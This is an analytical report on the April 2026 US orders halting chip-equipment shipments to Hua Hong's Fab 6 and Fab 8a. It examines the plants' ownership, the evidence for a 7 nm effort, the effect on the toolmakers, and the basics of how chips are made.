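# The two Hua Hong fabs targeted by the April 2026 US chip-tool restrictions

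## What happened in April 2026, and the background needed to follow it

Hua Hong, a state-owned group in Shanghai, is China's second-largest chipmaker. In late April 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered several makers of chipmaking equipment to stop certain shipments to two of the group's factories, according to Reuters' *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* (2026). US officials believe these factories may make China's most sophisticated chips, which would include chips for artificial intelligence (AI). One, Fab 6, is a working plant in Shanghai. The other, Fab 8a, does not appear on the company's website, and Reuters' sources think it is still under construction.

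The order raises three questions: which plants it targets, why Washington chose them, and how much the cutoff will reduce China's supply of AI chips. Documents alone cannot answer these questions because the Commerce Department has not published its letters. Outsiders know of the contents only through unnamed people who spoke to one news agency. Their accounts are decent evidence that the letters exist and concern two particular plants, but poor evidence for the details that will determine the effect, such as which machines now need a licence and whether spare parts do too. Those details mostly have to be inferred from earlier letters and the published export rules.

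### The letters and the reaction

In March 2026, Reuters reported that Hua Hong had developed manufacturing technology good enough for AI chips, and that Huali, the group's contract chipmaking business, was preparing a "7-nanometer" (7 nm) process in Shanghai. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was the only Chinese company already able to make such chips, Reuters noted in April. Sources also said that Huawei, the Chinese technology company on a US trade blacklist, planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. investingLive's *The OpenAI report today hit chipmakers hard and now there is this* (2026) reports that earlier in April, lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict Hua Hong and SMIC by name and push allied countries to match American controls.

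The Commerce Department sent the letters in the week before 28 April 2026, but the exact day was not reported. They were "is-informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on the recipient without a published rule. Karen Freifeld of Reuters broke the story on 28 April, citing two people familiar with the matter. They said at least a handful of companies had received a letter, and they believed these included the three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and Hua Hong and the three toolmakers did not immediately reply.

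Later accounts sound more certain than the Reuters report but have no better evidence. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, treats all three companies as certain recipients of the letters and calls the measure a ban. Reuters described them as probable recipients and the measure as a licensing requirement. The FDD brief and *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, both cite Reuters for the letters and add no new source. FDD also cautions that other American suppliers may have received letters, and that the order may cover more Hua Hong plants than the two reported in the press.

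The one relevant company filing doesn't settle the matter either. Applied Materials (2026), reporting on the quarter that ended on 26 April, warns investors that Washington keeps issuing new licensing requirements, but doesn't name any Chinese customer in that warning. The company had good reason to take any such letter seriously, because in February it had agreed to pay the Commerce Department $253 million over certain shipments to customers in China, and it could be barred from exporting some of its products if it breached that settlement.

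China is a large market for all three toolmakers. The figures below for Applied Materials and KLA come from the companies' own accounts, with KLA's taken from KLA (2026). Lam's figure is investingLive's estimate of China's share of its revenue, multiplied by the $5.84 billion of quarterly revenue in Lam Research (2026).

| Toolmaker | Revenue from China, latest quarter | Share of company revenue | Share price, 28 April |
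|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | about $2.0 billion | about 35% | −3.1% |
| Applied Materials | $2.09 billion | 27% | −5.8% |
| KLA | $0.83 billion | 24.3% | −4.7% |

That makes roughly $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year, from all customers in China, including memory-chip makers. One of Reuters' sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, which would be a large share of that total for two plants. The estimate is plausible mainly if one of the plants was about to order most of its machines, and the source was referring to a plant that was under construction or retooling for more advanced chips.

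Share prices are a less reliable guide to the damage than they seem. Chip stocks in general fell on 28 April. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reports a 3.6% fall in the main index of American-listed semiconductor shares, and attributes it to profit-taking and a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue. RTHK's *US stocks fall over renewed AI concerns* (2026) gives the same explanation and does not mention Hua Hong. The timing is more telling, because according to investingLive the toolmakers' shares were already down 5% to 6% when news of the letters came out. Two of the three closed above that level. Lam has the most to lose in China, and investingLive expected its shares to move most, but they fell least, and by less than the index. It is therefore hard to see investors' reaction to the letters in the closing prices. The next day Hua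 Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company, fell 4.29% in Shanghai. That fall is easier to connect with the news, though the listed company itself makes older kinds of chip.

China's first response neither confirmed the letters nor threatened retaliation. A Reuters correspondent asked about them at the foreign ministry's daily briefing on 29 April, and spokesperson Lin Jian replied in two sentences, according to the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on April 29, 2026* (2026). Lin referred to China's known position on American chip exports, although the question was about tools, and hoped that the United States would keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded".

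The mildness may be partly due to timing, since President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. In calls between senior officials before the summit, China voiced "serious concerns" over recent American trade restrictions. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Hold High-Level Calls Ahead of Potential Trump-Xi Summit* interprets the Chinese statement as including the Hua Hong letters among those restrictions. The summit went ahead, and by 25 June a questioner at a press conference of China's commerce ministry was asking whether a later American measure would upset the summit's outcomes (MOFCOM, 2026).

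### How a fab makes a chip

A chip is a small rectangle of silicon that holds transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the wiring between them. Factories called fabs build many identical chips on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon, before it is cut up. Modern fabs use wafers 300 mm across. A fab's size is therefore usually measured by the number of wafers it can process in a month. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 600 chips of 100 mm², a typical size for phone chips, but only about 60 of the largest AI chips.

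Some of those chips will not work. The share that work is called the yield, and it falls as chips get larger. If flaws land on the wafer at random, with one every 5 cm² on average, about 82% of 1 cm² chips will have no flaws, but only about 20% of 8 cm² chips will. Designers reduce this loss by putting spare circuits on big chips, so that a chip with a flaw in one corner can still be sold with that corner switched off. Even so, a fab new to a process can run at full capacity and produce few working chips.

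Many companies that design chips don't own a fab. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. SMIC and Hua Hong are foundries, and Huawei is the kind of customer they serve.

The fab builds each chip in layers, mainly using four kinds of tool. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator. The fab then spreads a light-sensitive coating over the film, and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the coating. A chemical bath washes away part of the coating and leaves the rest as a stencil. An etching tool removes film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Inspection tools look for defects and measure whether the lines have the right width and position before the fab starts the next layer.

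An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of these steps over several months, so inspection matters as much as the machines that do the shaping. If each of 500 steps spoiled just one chip in a thousand, about 40% of the chips would be lost, and a fab that could not tell which step was at fault could not fix it. KLA sells tools that help customers find nanometre-scale defects and so raise their yields.

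TrendForce lists the three American toolmakers' products as etching, deposition and process control (inspection and measurement) equipment. The list does not include lithography, where the dominant supplier is the Dutch company ASML. No report lists ASML as a recipient of the letters.

### Why AI chips need an advanced process

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), with 28 nm followed by 14 nm, then 7 nm and below. The number once matched a real dimension on the chip but is now only a name. On a typical 7 nm chip, the most tightly packed wires are about 40 nm apart, measured centre to centre. A lower number still means smaller transistors, more of them in the same area, and less energy used each time one switches.

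AI systems need all of this because they do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. A chip can do more of this work if it holds more arithmetic units and each one draws less power. Nvidia's largest 28 nm graphics processor, from 2015, held 8 billion transistors on 601 mm². Its A100, a 7 nm AI chip from 2020, held 54 billion on 826 mm², about five times as many per square millimetre. At the older density, the A100's transistors would cover about 4,100 mm², but a standard lithography machine cannot print a chip larger than 858 mm².

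A determined buyer could split the work among five 28 nm chips instead. Google's first in-house AI chip, in service from 2015, was a 28 nm design, though it only ran models that other machines had trained, and Google used newer processes for its successors. Five chips in place of one take about five times the silicon, draw far more electricity for the same work, and lose time and energy passing data to one another. Across the tens of thousands of chips in a large data centre, these drawbacks make 28 nm AI chips uncompetitive.

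7 nm is several generations behind the frontier. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that leads the industry, reached volume production at 7 nm in 2018. For China, though, 7 nm is close to the best available. investingLive describes SMIC as making 7 nm chips for Huawei and only starting trial runs at 5 nm. A second Chinese foundry with a working 7 nm process would therefore matter a good deal to Huawei, which has had one domestic supplier for its most advanced chips.

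Reuters notes that Huali's website lists 28 nm and 22 nm technology for Fab 6, and 22 nm is a modest refinement of 28 nm. If the plant could make nothing more advanced, cutting it off would barely affect China's supply of AI chips. The US case therefore depends on the plant being capable of more than the website lists.

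## Which plants the letters named, and who owns them

Fab 6 is a working factory in Kangqiao, in the east of Shanghai. It almost certainly belongs to Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing (Huali Integrated), which Hua Hong Group controls. Fab 8a is much harder to identify because Reuters gave no address, size or opening date for it. The best candidate is a large building project, also in Kangqiao, that Huali Integrated put out to tender, but no published source yet connects that project with the name Fab 8a.

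Neither plant appears to belong to Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company. Its filings suggest that it does not own Fab 6 and that its shareholders are not paying for the 7 nm work there. The names are easy to confuse because the listed company bought a different Huali company in 2026, Shanghai Huali Microelectronics Corporation (Huali Micro). The Reuters report, as carried by The Standard, uses nearly the same name, "Huali Microelectronics", for the group's whole contract chipmaking business.

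### The group's numbered fabs

In early April 2026, a few weeks before the letters, the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked Hua Hong Semiconductor about the Huali Micro purchase, including whether the parent group would still own chipmaking businesses that competed with the listed company. Hua Hong Semiconductor's May reply, *关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函回复* (2026), is the best public guide to who owns which fab. It lists each of the listed company's fabs with its legal owner and range of processes.

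That list leaves out the Huali plants, which were not part of the listed company at the time. Caixin Global's *China’s No. 2 Chip Foundry to Absorb Chipmaking Sibling in State-Backed Consolidation* (2025) identifies Huali Micro's plant as Fab 5, which opened in April 2011. A company profile from ISES, which organises semiconductor conferences, lists two Shanghai fabs for Huali, Fab 5 and Fab 6. The Wikipedia article *Hua Hong Semiconductor* gives the districts of the Shanghai fabs, and Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives the locations of the plants in Wuxi, a city west of Shanghai.

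| Fab | Place | Process | Legal owner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jinqiao, Shanghai | 95 nm and above | Shanghai Huahong Grace | Exchange reply; place from Wikipedia |
| 2 | Zhangjiang, Shanghai | 180 nm and above | Shanghai Huahong Grace | Exchange reply; place from Wikipedia |
| 3 | Zhangjiang, Shanghai | 90 nm and above | Shanghai Huahong Grace | Exchange reply; place from Wikipedia |
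| 5 | Zhangjiang, Shanghai | 65/55 nm and 40 nm | Huali Micro | Process from exchange reply; owner from Caixin Global; place from Wikipedia |
| 6 | Kangqiao, Shanghai | 28/22 nm | Huali Integrated (inferred) | Process from The Standard; place from Wikipedia |
| 7 | Wuxi | 90 nm to 65/55 nm | Hua Hong Wuxi | Exchange reply; place from annual report |
| 8a | Not public | Not public | Not public | Name from The Standard |
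| 9 | Wuxi | 65/55 nm to 40 nm | Hua Hong Manufacturing | Exchange reply; place from annual report |

Fabs 1, 2 and 3 use the older 200 mm wafer size, and the other working plants use 300 mm. Shanghai Huahong Grace, Hua Hong Wuxi and Hua Hong Manufacturing are subsidiaries of the listed company. Fab 4 does not appear in any of these lists.

Sources conflict on only one working plant, Fab 5. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page credits it with 28 nm production as well, and with 35,000 wafers a month. Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange that Huali Micro's processes are 65/55 nm and 40 nm, with capacity for 38,000 wafers a month. The company's figures are more reliable because it is legally responsible for what it tells the exchange.

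The listed company has recently invested in older kinds of chip. The South China Morning Post's *Hua Hong Semiconductor gets state backing for US$6.7 billion wafer fab* describes the project that became Fab 9 as a plant for 65, 55 and 40 nm chips, and the annual report gives its planned capacity as 83,000 wafers a month. Any work the group may be doing on much more advanced chips is happening elsewhere.

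### Fab 6

Construction of the Kangqiao plant began at the end of 2016. *New wafer plant to tap demand*, from the Shanghai news site SHINE, reported that Huali planned to invest 38.7 billion yuan (about $5.7 billion at the time), start production in 2018 at 10,000 wafers a month, and reach about 40,000 a month by 2022. When the first machines moved in, SHINE's *Shanghai's biggest invested chip plant to start trial output* reported that trial production was due at the end of 2018 and called the plant the city's biggest investment in a semiconductor project. The figure of 40,000 wafers a month was a target set before the plant opened and may not match its current output.

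According to SHINE's first report, Huali also planned for the plant to run 28 to 14 nm processes, while its website now lists 28 and 22 nm. The original range matters because Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange that a foundry settles a fab's process when it plans the investment, and that going below 40 nm requires new deposition, etching and lithography together. So Huali intended this site for more advanced work than it now advertises, although the 7 nm development that Reuters reported there would go beyond the original plan.

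Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, gives floor and cleanroom figures for a Huali project in Shanghai, but they are not safe to use for Fab 6 because it is unclear which plant they describe. Exyte lists 28 to 14 nm technology, 130,000 m² of floor space and 34,000 m² of cleanroom, the filtered space where the tools stand. The process range matches Fab 6 exactly and does not match Fab 5, because Huali Micro started out at 65/55 nm. But Exyte calls the project Huali's first greenfield fab, and the page's web address contains "Fab1", Huali's name for its older plant. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, reported in March 2017 that Huali's Fab 1 was running at full capacity, when the Kangqiao plant was still under construction. Exyte may have attached the wrong process range to the older plant or the wrong label to the newer one.

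### Who runs Fab 6

Several pieces of evidence show that the listed company's 2026 purchase did not include Fab 6, although two sources, taken literally, imply that it did. SHINE named Shanghai Huali Microelectronics as the builder of the Kangqiao plant, and the ISES profile puts both Huali fabs under that company's brand, HLMC.

Huali Micro's most advanced process is 40 nm, so another company must own a plant running 28 and 22 nm. The obvious candidate is Huali Integrated. It was incorporated on 8 August 2016, according to the annual report, about four months before work started at Kangqiao, and it was the client for the later building project there. The group often sets up a separate company for a new plant, as it did for Fab 7 and Fab 9.

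The listed company's deal report, Hua Hong Semiconductor's *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易报告书摘要（修订稿）* (2026), shows what the company's 2025 balance sheet would have looked like with Huali Micro included. Total assets rise from 100.1 billion yuan to 106.1 billion, so all of Huali Micro, including Fab 5, adds about 6 billion yuan. A 38.7 billion yuan plant is hard to fit into that figure, even after years of depreciation.

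The press had some reason to treat the two Huali companies as one, because they shared managers. Junjun Tang, later president of the listed company, was president of Huali Integrated from its founding until March 2019 while also holding senior posts at Huali Micro. Huali Micro also owned shares in Huali Integrated, according to the annual report for 2023. If it still does, the listed company has acquired an indirect interest in Fab 6, but given the 6 billion yuan, that interest must be small, and it does not bring control.

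In its reply to the exchange, Hua Hong Semiconductor listed fifteen companies that its parents controlled at the end of 2025, not counting itself, its subsidiaries and Huali Micro. It marked three of them as doing foundry work. One is Huali Integrated, and the other two are identified only as "Company A" and "Company B".

A few lines later, the company states that once it owns Huali Micro, the only other foundry business in the group will be Company A and its subsidiaries. Both statements can be true only if Huali Integrated and Company B are subsidiaries of Company A. The order of the list also fits this reading. It starts with companies that the parents hold directly, including Company A, and then gives those companies' subsidiaries, ending with Huali Integrated and Company B.

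The ownership of Fab 6 then runs from the Shanghai city government's state-assets commission to Hua Hong Group, then Company A, then Huali Integrated. Only Company A's real name is missing from this chain. Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange that the Company A side makes chips below 40 nm, mainly logic chips, which do computing, and that its customers want higher performance and faster clock speeds. It gave no lower limit, so "below 40 nm" could describe a plant that makes 7 nm chips as well as one that makes 28 nm chips.

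Hua Hong Semiconductor had a reason to stress this distinction, because it had to persuade the exchange that its parent would not compete with it. But its lawyers and financial adviser interviewed staff at the group and at Company A before endorsing its answer, and the company would face penalties if the answer were false. The answer is much better evidence of who owns which plant than a press report's use of a shared brand name.

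### Fab 8a

Reuters reported little about Fab 8a beyond its name and the belief that it is under construction. The rest is inference.

The listed company's own fabs are numbered 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9. The Huali side of the group has 5 and 6, and may well have 8 too. Hua Hong Semiconductor keeps to 40 nm and above, so a plant that worries US officials would also fit better under Company A. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the numbers do not strictly follow the order of building (Fab 3 dates from 2000 and Fab 2 from 2006), and a list of existing plants might omit an unfinished one.

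The letter in the name probably marks one part of a larger plant. GMT8 Press' *Taiji Industrial* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a consortium won a 3.78 billion yuan contract to build "FAB9B" for the listed company, which already had a Fab 9. If the group names its other plants the same way, a Fab 8b may be planned.

The strongest candidate for the site is the second phase of Huali Integrated's chip plant at Kangqiao, at 6 Liangteng Road in Pudong. Gelonghui's *上海建工(600170.SH):聯合體中標康橋二期集成電路生產線廠房及配套設施建設項目*, from a Chinese financial news service, reports that a consortium including a subsidiary of Shanghai Construction Group won a 9.88 billion yuan contract from Huali Integrated to design and build it. The contract covers fab buildings and supporting facilities with a total floor area of 734,333 m². That is more than five times the size of the Huali fab that Exyte describes, whichever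 one that is, and leaves ample room for more than one production line. Eleven Technology is the lead contractor on both this project and Fab 9B.

The timing also fits. The notice, dated 7 April with no year, allows 60 days for design and 1,158 days for construction. If the year was 2024, which seems most likely, the work should finish around the middle of 2027. If it was 2023, the work would finish in August 2026, and if it was 2025, in the middle of 2028. In each case the buildings would still have been unfinished when the Commerce Department sent its letters. A chipmaker can start installing tools before the whole site is finished, so the plant's owner could well have been about to place equipment orders large enough to explain the estimate of billions of dollars in lost sales.

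Huali Integrated could have planned the second phase as an ordinary 28 nm expansion. Liang, in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, names Huali among the Chinese foundries adding 28 nm capacity, and the project's name and floor area do not reveal which chips the company means to make there. Even if this is Fab 8a, the construction notice is evidence of a large new plant but does not show that the plant is advanced.

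The Kangqiao site is a reasonable guess for Fab 8a's location, but the case for Company B as its owner is much weaker. Hua Hong Semiconductor describes Company B's business in exactly the words it uses for Huali Integrated's: developing, designing, processing, making and selling integrated circuits. Setting up a new company for a new plant would also fit the group's habit. But the tender for the second phase at Kangqiao was in Huali Integrated's name. If Fab 8a is that project, Company B would have to be taking over or renting a plant whose buildings Huali Integrated commissioned. Alternatively, Company B may own Fab 8a at a different site. An environmental approval or building permit that used the name Fab 8 would settle the question.

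### The Huali Micro purchase and the 7.56 billion yuan

Hua Hong Semiconductor announced its plan to buy Huali Micro in August 2025. Both companies belonged to the same group and sold 65/55 nm and 40 nm manufacturing, and the purchase fulfilled a promise to end this competition, made when Hua Hong Semiconductor listed in Shanghai in 2023. Hua Hong Semiconductor already held about 2.5% of Huali Micro. In the deal report, it agreed to buy the other 97.5% for 8.27 billion yuan from Hua Hong Group and three state-backed investment funds, including the second phase of China's national chip fund.

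Chen (2026) reported on 14 September, in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*, that the company had issued the shares to pay for the purchase. By then the listed company had changed its name to Hua Hong Grace, the name on its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (华虹宏力, 2026). The new name is another source of confusion, because the subsidiary that runs Fabs 1, 2 and 3 had long used almost the same one.

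Alongside the purchase, the company planned to raise up to 7.56 billion yuan by selling new shares to no more than 35 investors. Press reports have tied this money to the group's 7 nm effort. The deal report gives these uses for it:

| Use | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading Huali Micro's technology | 3.29 | 43.6% |
| Developing Huali Micro's specialty processes and bringing them into production | 0.56 | 7.4% |
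| Working capital, debt repayment and advisers' fees | 3.70 | 49.0% |

TrendForce's *China Foundry Push Accelerates with Nexchip RMB 35.5B Phase IV* (2026) gives the same purposes in English. Chips made with specialty processes get their value from features such as built-in memory or high-voltage tolerance, not mainly from small transistors. Both named projects belong to Huali Micro, whose chips include image sensors, Wi-Fi chips and display drivers. The 7 nm work that Reuters described is at Fab 6, which is part of a different company.

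Using the money to move to smaller process nodes would defeat the purpose of the deal, although the vague phrase "upgrading technology" could be read to allow it. Hua Hong Semiconductor persuaded the exchange by promising to stay at 40 nm and above while Company A stayed below. If it spent the money on a 7 nm line at Huali Micro, it would recreate the competition it had just told the exchange was over.

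The 3.70 billion yuan for general purposes has fewer restrictions on its use, but Huali Integrated is outside the listed company. Sending it money would therefore be a deal with a related company, which stock exchange rules generally require a listed company to disclose above a certain size. The purchase itself also gave the parent no cash. The company first planned to pay in a mix of shares and cash, Caixin Global reported, but the final terms are all shares, and Hua Hong Group cannot sell its new shares for 36 months. The group's holding in the listed company rose from about 20% to 24.5%, before any sale of shares to new investors.

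The deal may still help the 7 nm effort indirectly. If outside investors pay for Huali Micro's upgrades, Hua Hong Group can spend more on Fab 6. The same is true of any money that enters a state-owned group, and this is a much weaker claim than saying that investors in the listed company are funding 7 nm chips.

### What "shipments to Huali" may add

After describing the two facilities, the Reuters report adds, again citing sources, that the letters "also aim to prevent shipments to Huali". How much this extends the restrictions beyond those two plants, if at all, depends on which Huali the name refers to.

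Naming Huali as well as Fab 6 may add very little, since Huali operates the plant and a letter that stops deliveries to Fab 6 also stops deliveries to Huali there. But it would close a gap, because a supplier could otherwise send a tool to a Huali office or warehouse and Huali could then move it to the fab.

On a broader reading, the letters cover everything that Huali buys, including tools for Fab 5. They would then affect a business with revenue of about 5.1 billion yuan in 2025, none of it from chips below 40 nm. Washington would have little reason to care about those chips themselves, but it might worry that tools bought for Fab 5 would be moved to Fab 6. Both fabs are in Pudong and have had managers in common, and many tools that work at 40 nm are also useful in a more advanced line. The purchase makes this reading more harmful to China, because Fab 5 now belongs to the listed company,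 which told the exchange that it would combine its purchasing of key equipment with Huali Micro's.

Which plants the letters restrict could depend on the exact legal name used. A letter that named no company except Shanghai Huali Microelectronics Corporation, the name closest to the one in the press, would restrict the owner of Fab 5 but not the apparent owner of Fab 6. It would then cover Fab 6 only if it also named the fab itself. A letter that named Huali Integrated would cover Fab 6 and, if the Kangqiao guess is right, Fab 8a, but might miss a plant that belonged to Company B.

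The listed company's disclosures are weak evidence for the narrower reading. Hua Hong Semiconductor revised the deal report in May 2026, after the letters had become public. The report's risk warnings cover export controls on chipmaking equipment and materials in general terms but do not mention letters aimed at Huali. If the company believed that Huali, which it was about to buy, had just lost access to American tools, it should have told investors. It may not have known, since the Commerce Department sent the letters to the toolmakers and not to their customers.

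## How strong the evidence is that these fabs can make advanced chips

The Commerce Department has not publicly said why it chose these two plants. Based on the evidence available by April 2026, Huali was likely developing a 7 nm process at Fab 6 with Huawei's help. There is much less evidence that Fab 6 could make working 7 nm chips in quantity, and no direct evidence of what Fab 8a is for.

### The press reports

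Most of what outsiders know comes from one Reuters article of 16 March 2026, which Dawn ran in full as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Four people told Reuters that Hua Hong Group had developed technology that could produce AI chips, and that Huali was readying a 7 nm process in Shanghai. Some other details came from a single person. All the sources spoke anonymously, and Hua Hong Group, Huali, Hua Hong Semiconductor and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment.

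Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* had already reported, citing three people, that Hua Hong had joined SMIC's effort to make advanced chips because central and local governments were demanding more domestic production. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarised that article on 25 February, about three weeks before the Reuters report. In late April, Reuters' story about the letters, carried by The Standard, added that Huawei planned to move some production to Hua Hong.

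| Claim | People cited | Outlet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong has joined the effort to make advanced chips | 3 | Nikkei Asia, February |
| Huawei has given Hua Hong some technical support | 1 | Nikkei Asia, February |
| Huali is readying a 7 nm process in Shanghai | 4 | Reuters, March |
| Huawei has worked with Hua Hong on 7 nm technology | 3 | Reuters, March |
| Huali plans its first 7 nm production capacity by the end of 2026 | 2 | Reuters, March |
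| Development at Fab 6 began in 2025, with help from Chinese toolmakers | 1 | Reuters, March |
| The chip designer Biren is using the line for a tape-out | 1 | Reuters, March |
| Huawei plans to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong | Number not given | Reuters in The Standard, April |

Reuters had four sources, which is a good number for a claim like this, and Nikkei Asia also reported Huawei's involvement. But nobody outside Reuters can tell whether the four people learned of the work separately or from the same place. Some of them may also have spoken to Nikkei Asia, so the two reports may not be independent.

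The sources in the Nikkei Asia report support the claims about the direction of Hua Hong's plans and Huawei's part in them, but not necessarily the claim about a 7 nm process. "Advanced" doesn't specify a process node, and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, which discusses the same report, describes Hua Hong as expanding capacity for 28 nm and 22 nm chips.

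Only one source placed the work at Fab 6. The four main sources mentioned Huali's plant in Shanghai without saying which of its two plants there they meant. They probably meant Fab 6, because Fab 5 makes nothing finer than 40 nm and would be a much worse place to start the work.

The March article appears to make one mistake, which is to link the 7 nm work to the listed company's purchase of Huali and the 7.56 billion yuan share sale. That purchase covered Huali Micro and Fab 5. An engineer or supplier on the project might well not know which Huali company owned which plant, so the mistake barely weakens the technical claims. Investors seem to have made the same connection, as Reuters reported that shares in Hua Hong Semiconductor, which does not appear to own Fab 6, rose 12% that day.

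The letters themselves add only a little to the evidence, because outsiders don't know what US officials had to go on besides the Reuters article. The letters went out only about five weeks after the article, which may have been part of the reason for them. Officials may well have had other information, from intelligence that journalists never see or from American toolmakers, which install and service machines in Chinese fabs and can see a plant's orders change when it moves to a finer process.

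Huali's website lists 28 and 22 nm for Fab 6, but this is weak evidence that the fab cannot make more advanced chips, because Chinese chipmakers have good reason to keep quiet about work that could bring new American restrictions. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as "advanced", although it has made chips of roughly the 7 nm class for years.

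### The 14 nm plan that Huali put aside

Huali was planning for finer processes long before these reports. Its 2016 plan for Fab 6 went down to 14 nm. By January 2023 it had apparently put the 14 nm plan aside. He Hui, semiconductor research director at the consultancy Omdia, told the South China Morning Post that a Hua Hong subsidiary had a roadmap for 14 nm chips at its Shanghai fabs but would not pursue it, because the risks were high and it could not get the tools. Washington had sharply tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment three months earlier.

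Huali's earlier plan for 14 nm makes the 7 nm claim more plausible, because the company had probably done some of the research and chosen a building that could take the extra tools. But the history also counts against the claim, because the obstacle He described was a shortage of tools, which the US government did not remove. If Huali started work on an even harder process in 2025, something else must have changed.

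Later in 2023, Huawei put a 7 nm chip made by SMIC into a phone, which proved that a Chinese foundry could reach that level under American controls. Beijing was also organising the industry around Huawei. *Chip race China gives Huawei steering wheel*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes a government initiative, reportedly launched in March 2023, with Huawei, SMIC and two Chinese toolmakers at its centre. Chinese demand for AI chips had also grown much faster than SMIC's supply. These developments make it believable that Hua Hong changed its mind, but they did not give Huali the machines it lacked.

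### What changes between 28 nm and 7 nm

A transistor's gate turns on and off the current flowing through a strip of silicon called the channel. On a 28 nm chip, the channel lies flat in the surface of the wafer, under the gate. If designers make the channel much shorter, current leaks through the silicon underneath, where the gate has little control. Most foundries solved this at 16 or 14 nm by standing the channel up as a thin wall, called a fin, and wrapping the gate around three sides. A 7 nm chip uses the same kind of transistor with smaller, more tightly packed fins.

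Fins, the thin walls in a chip's transistors, are difficult to make because small differences in their thickness or slope change how a transistor behaves, and a fab has to make billions of them on every chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. Its fins are about nine and a half times as tall as they are wide, and the measurements imply that they are roughly 5 nm thick, 50 nm high and 32 nm apart.

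The wiring gets finer too, and here the fab runs into a limit set by light. The closest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, is

smallest spacing = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture),

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The deep ultraviolet light in these machines has a wavelength of 193 nm. A machine that works in air has a numerical aperture of up to 0.93, which gives a limit of about 104 nm. Putting water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 71 nm. In practice, fabs stop at around 80 nm.

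The densest wires on a typical 28 nm chip are about 90 nm apart, so a 28 nm plant needs immersion machines but can print those wires in one exposure. At 7 nm the spacing falls to about 40 nm, roughly half the smallest spacing an immersion machine can print in one exposure.

Chipmakers get around this with multiple patterning. In the most common version, the fab prints a row of ridges 80 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film off the flat surfaces so that it remains only on the two sides of each ridge. The fab then removes the ridges, leaving strips of film 40 nm apart that serve as the stencil for the real pattern. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes fins 32 nm apart by doing this twice, starting with ridges printed 128 nm apart.

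A 28 nm plant is a reasonable starting point for making advanced chips because it already has the right class of lithography machine, a suitable cleanroom and engineers who know how to run an immersion line. TSMC's first 7 nm process went into volume production without EUV, which shows that the method can work well. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, from the German technology news site heise, suggests that Hua Hong might be using older ASML machines in the same way.

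The method can lower yield because every extra round can add a flaw or put one pattern slightly out of line with the last. heise notes that ASML is not allowed to sell China the machines that align patterns most accurately. Huali would also need many more deposition and etching steps than it uses at 28 nm, and experience with fins, which the 28 and 22 nm chips it advertises do not need.

### How Huali could have moved so fast

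The reported schedule is hard to explain if Huali developed the process alone. SMIC began making 14 nm chips with fins in 2019 and, according to Ahmad and Wagner, was shipping its first 7 nm chips by 2022. SMIC needed about three years even though it already knew how to make fins. Huali reportedly started in 2025 and is due to have its first production capacity by the end of 2026, though it has never sold a 14 nm chip.

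Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had done it. The obvious explanation is that someone else supplied the process. Soon after the Reuters report, heise considered it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis stated as fact that SMIC was licensing N+3 and its predecessor, N+2, to Hua Hong "at the government's direction rather than by choice".

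The remark is unsourced and takes up one sentence near the end of an article about a phone chip. It was published after the letters, so it was not part of the public case in April. But it would explain the short schedule, and it agrees with what Nikkei Asia's sources said about government pressure.

A licence would also make Huawei's reported plan much more practical. Engineers design a chip around the detailed rules of one manufacturing process, and moving it to a different process can mean redoing much of the physical design. If Hua Hong ran the same process as SMIC, Huawei could move production of an existing AI chip there with far less work.

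Even a complete set of instructions would not give Huali a working line. A recipe for etching a fin depends on the particular machine, the chemicals and dozens of settings, so Huali would have to adapt it to its own equipment. SMIC's engineers would know many things that the documents leave out, but they have little reason to share them with a competitor.

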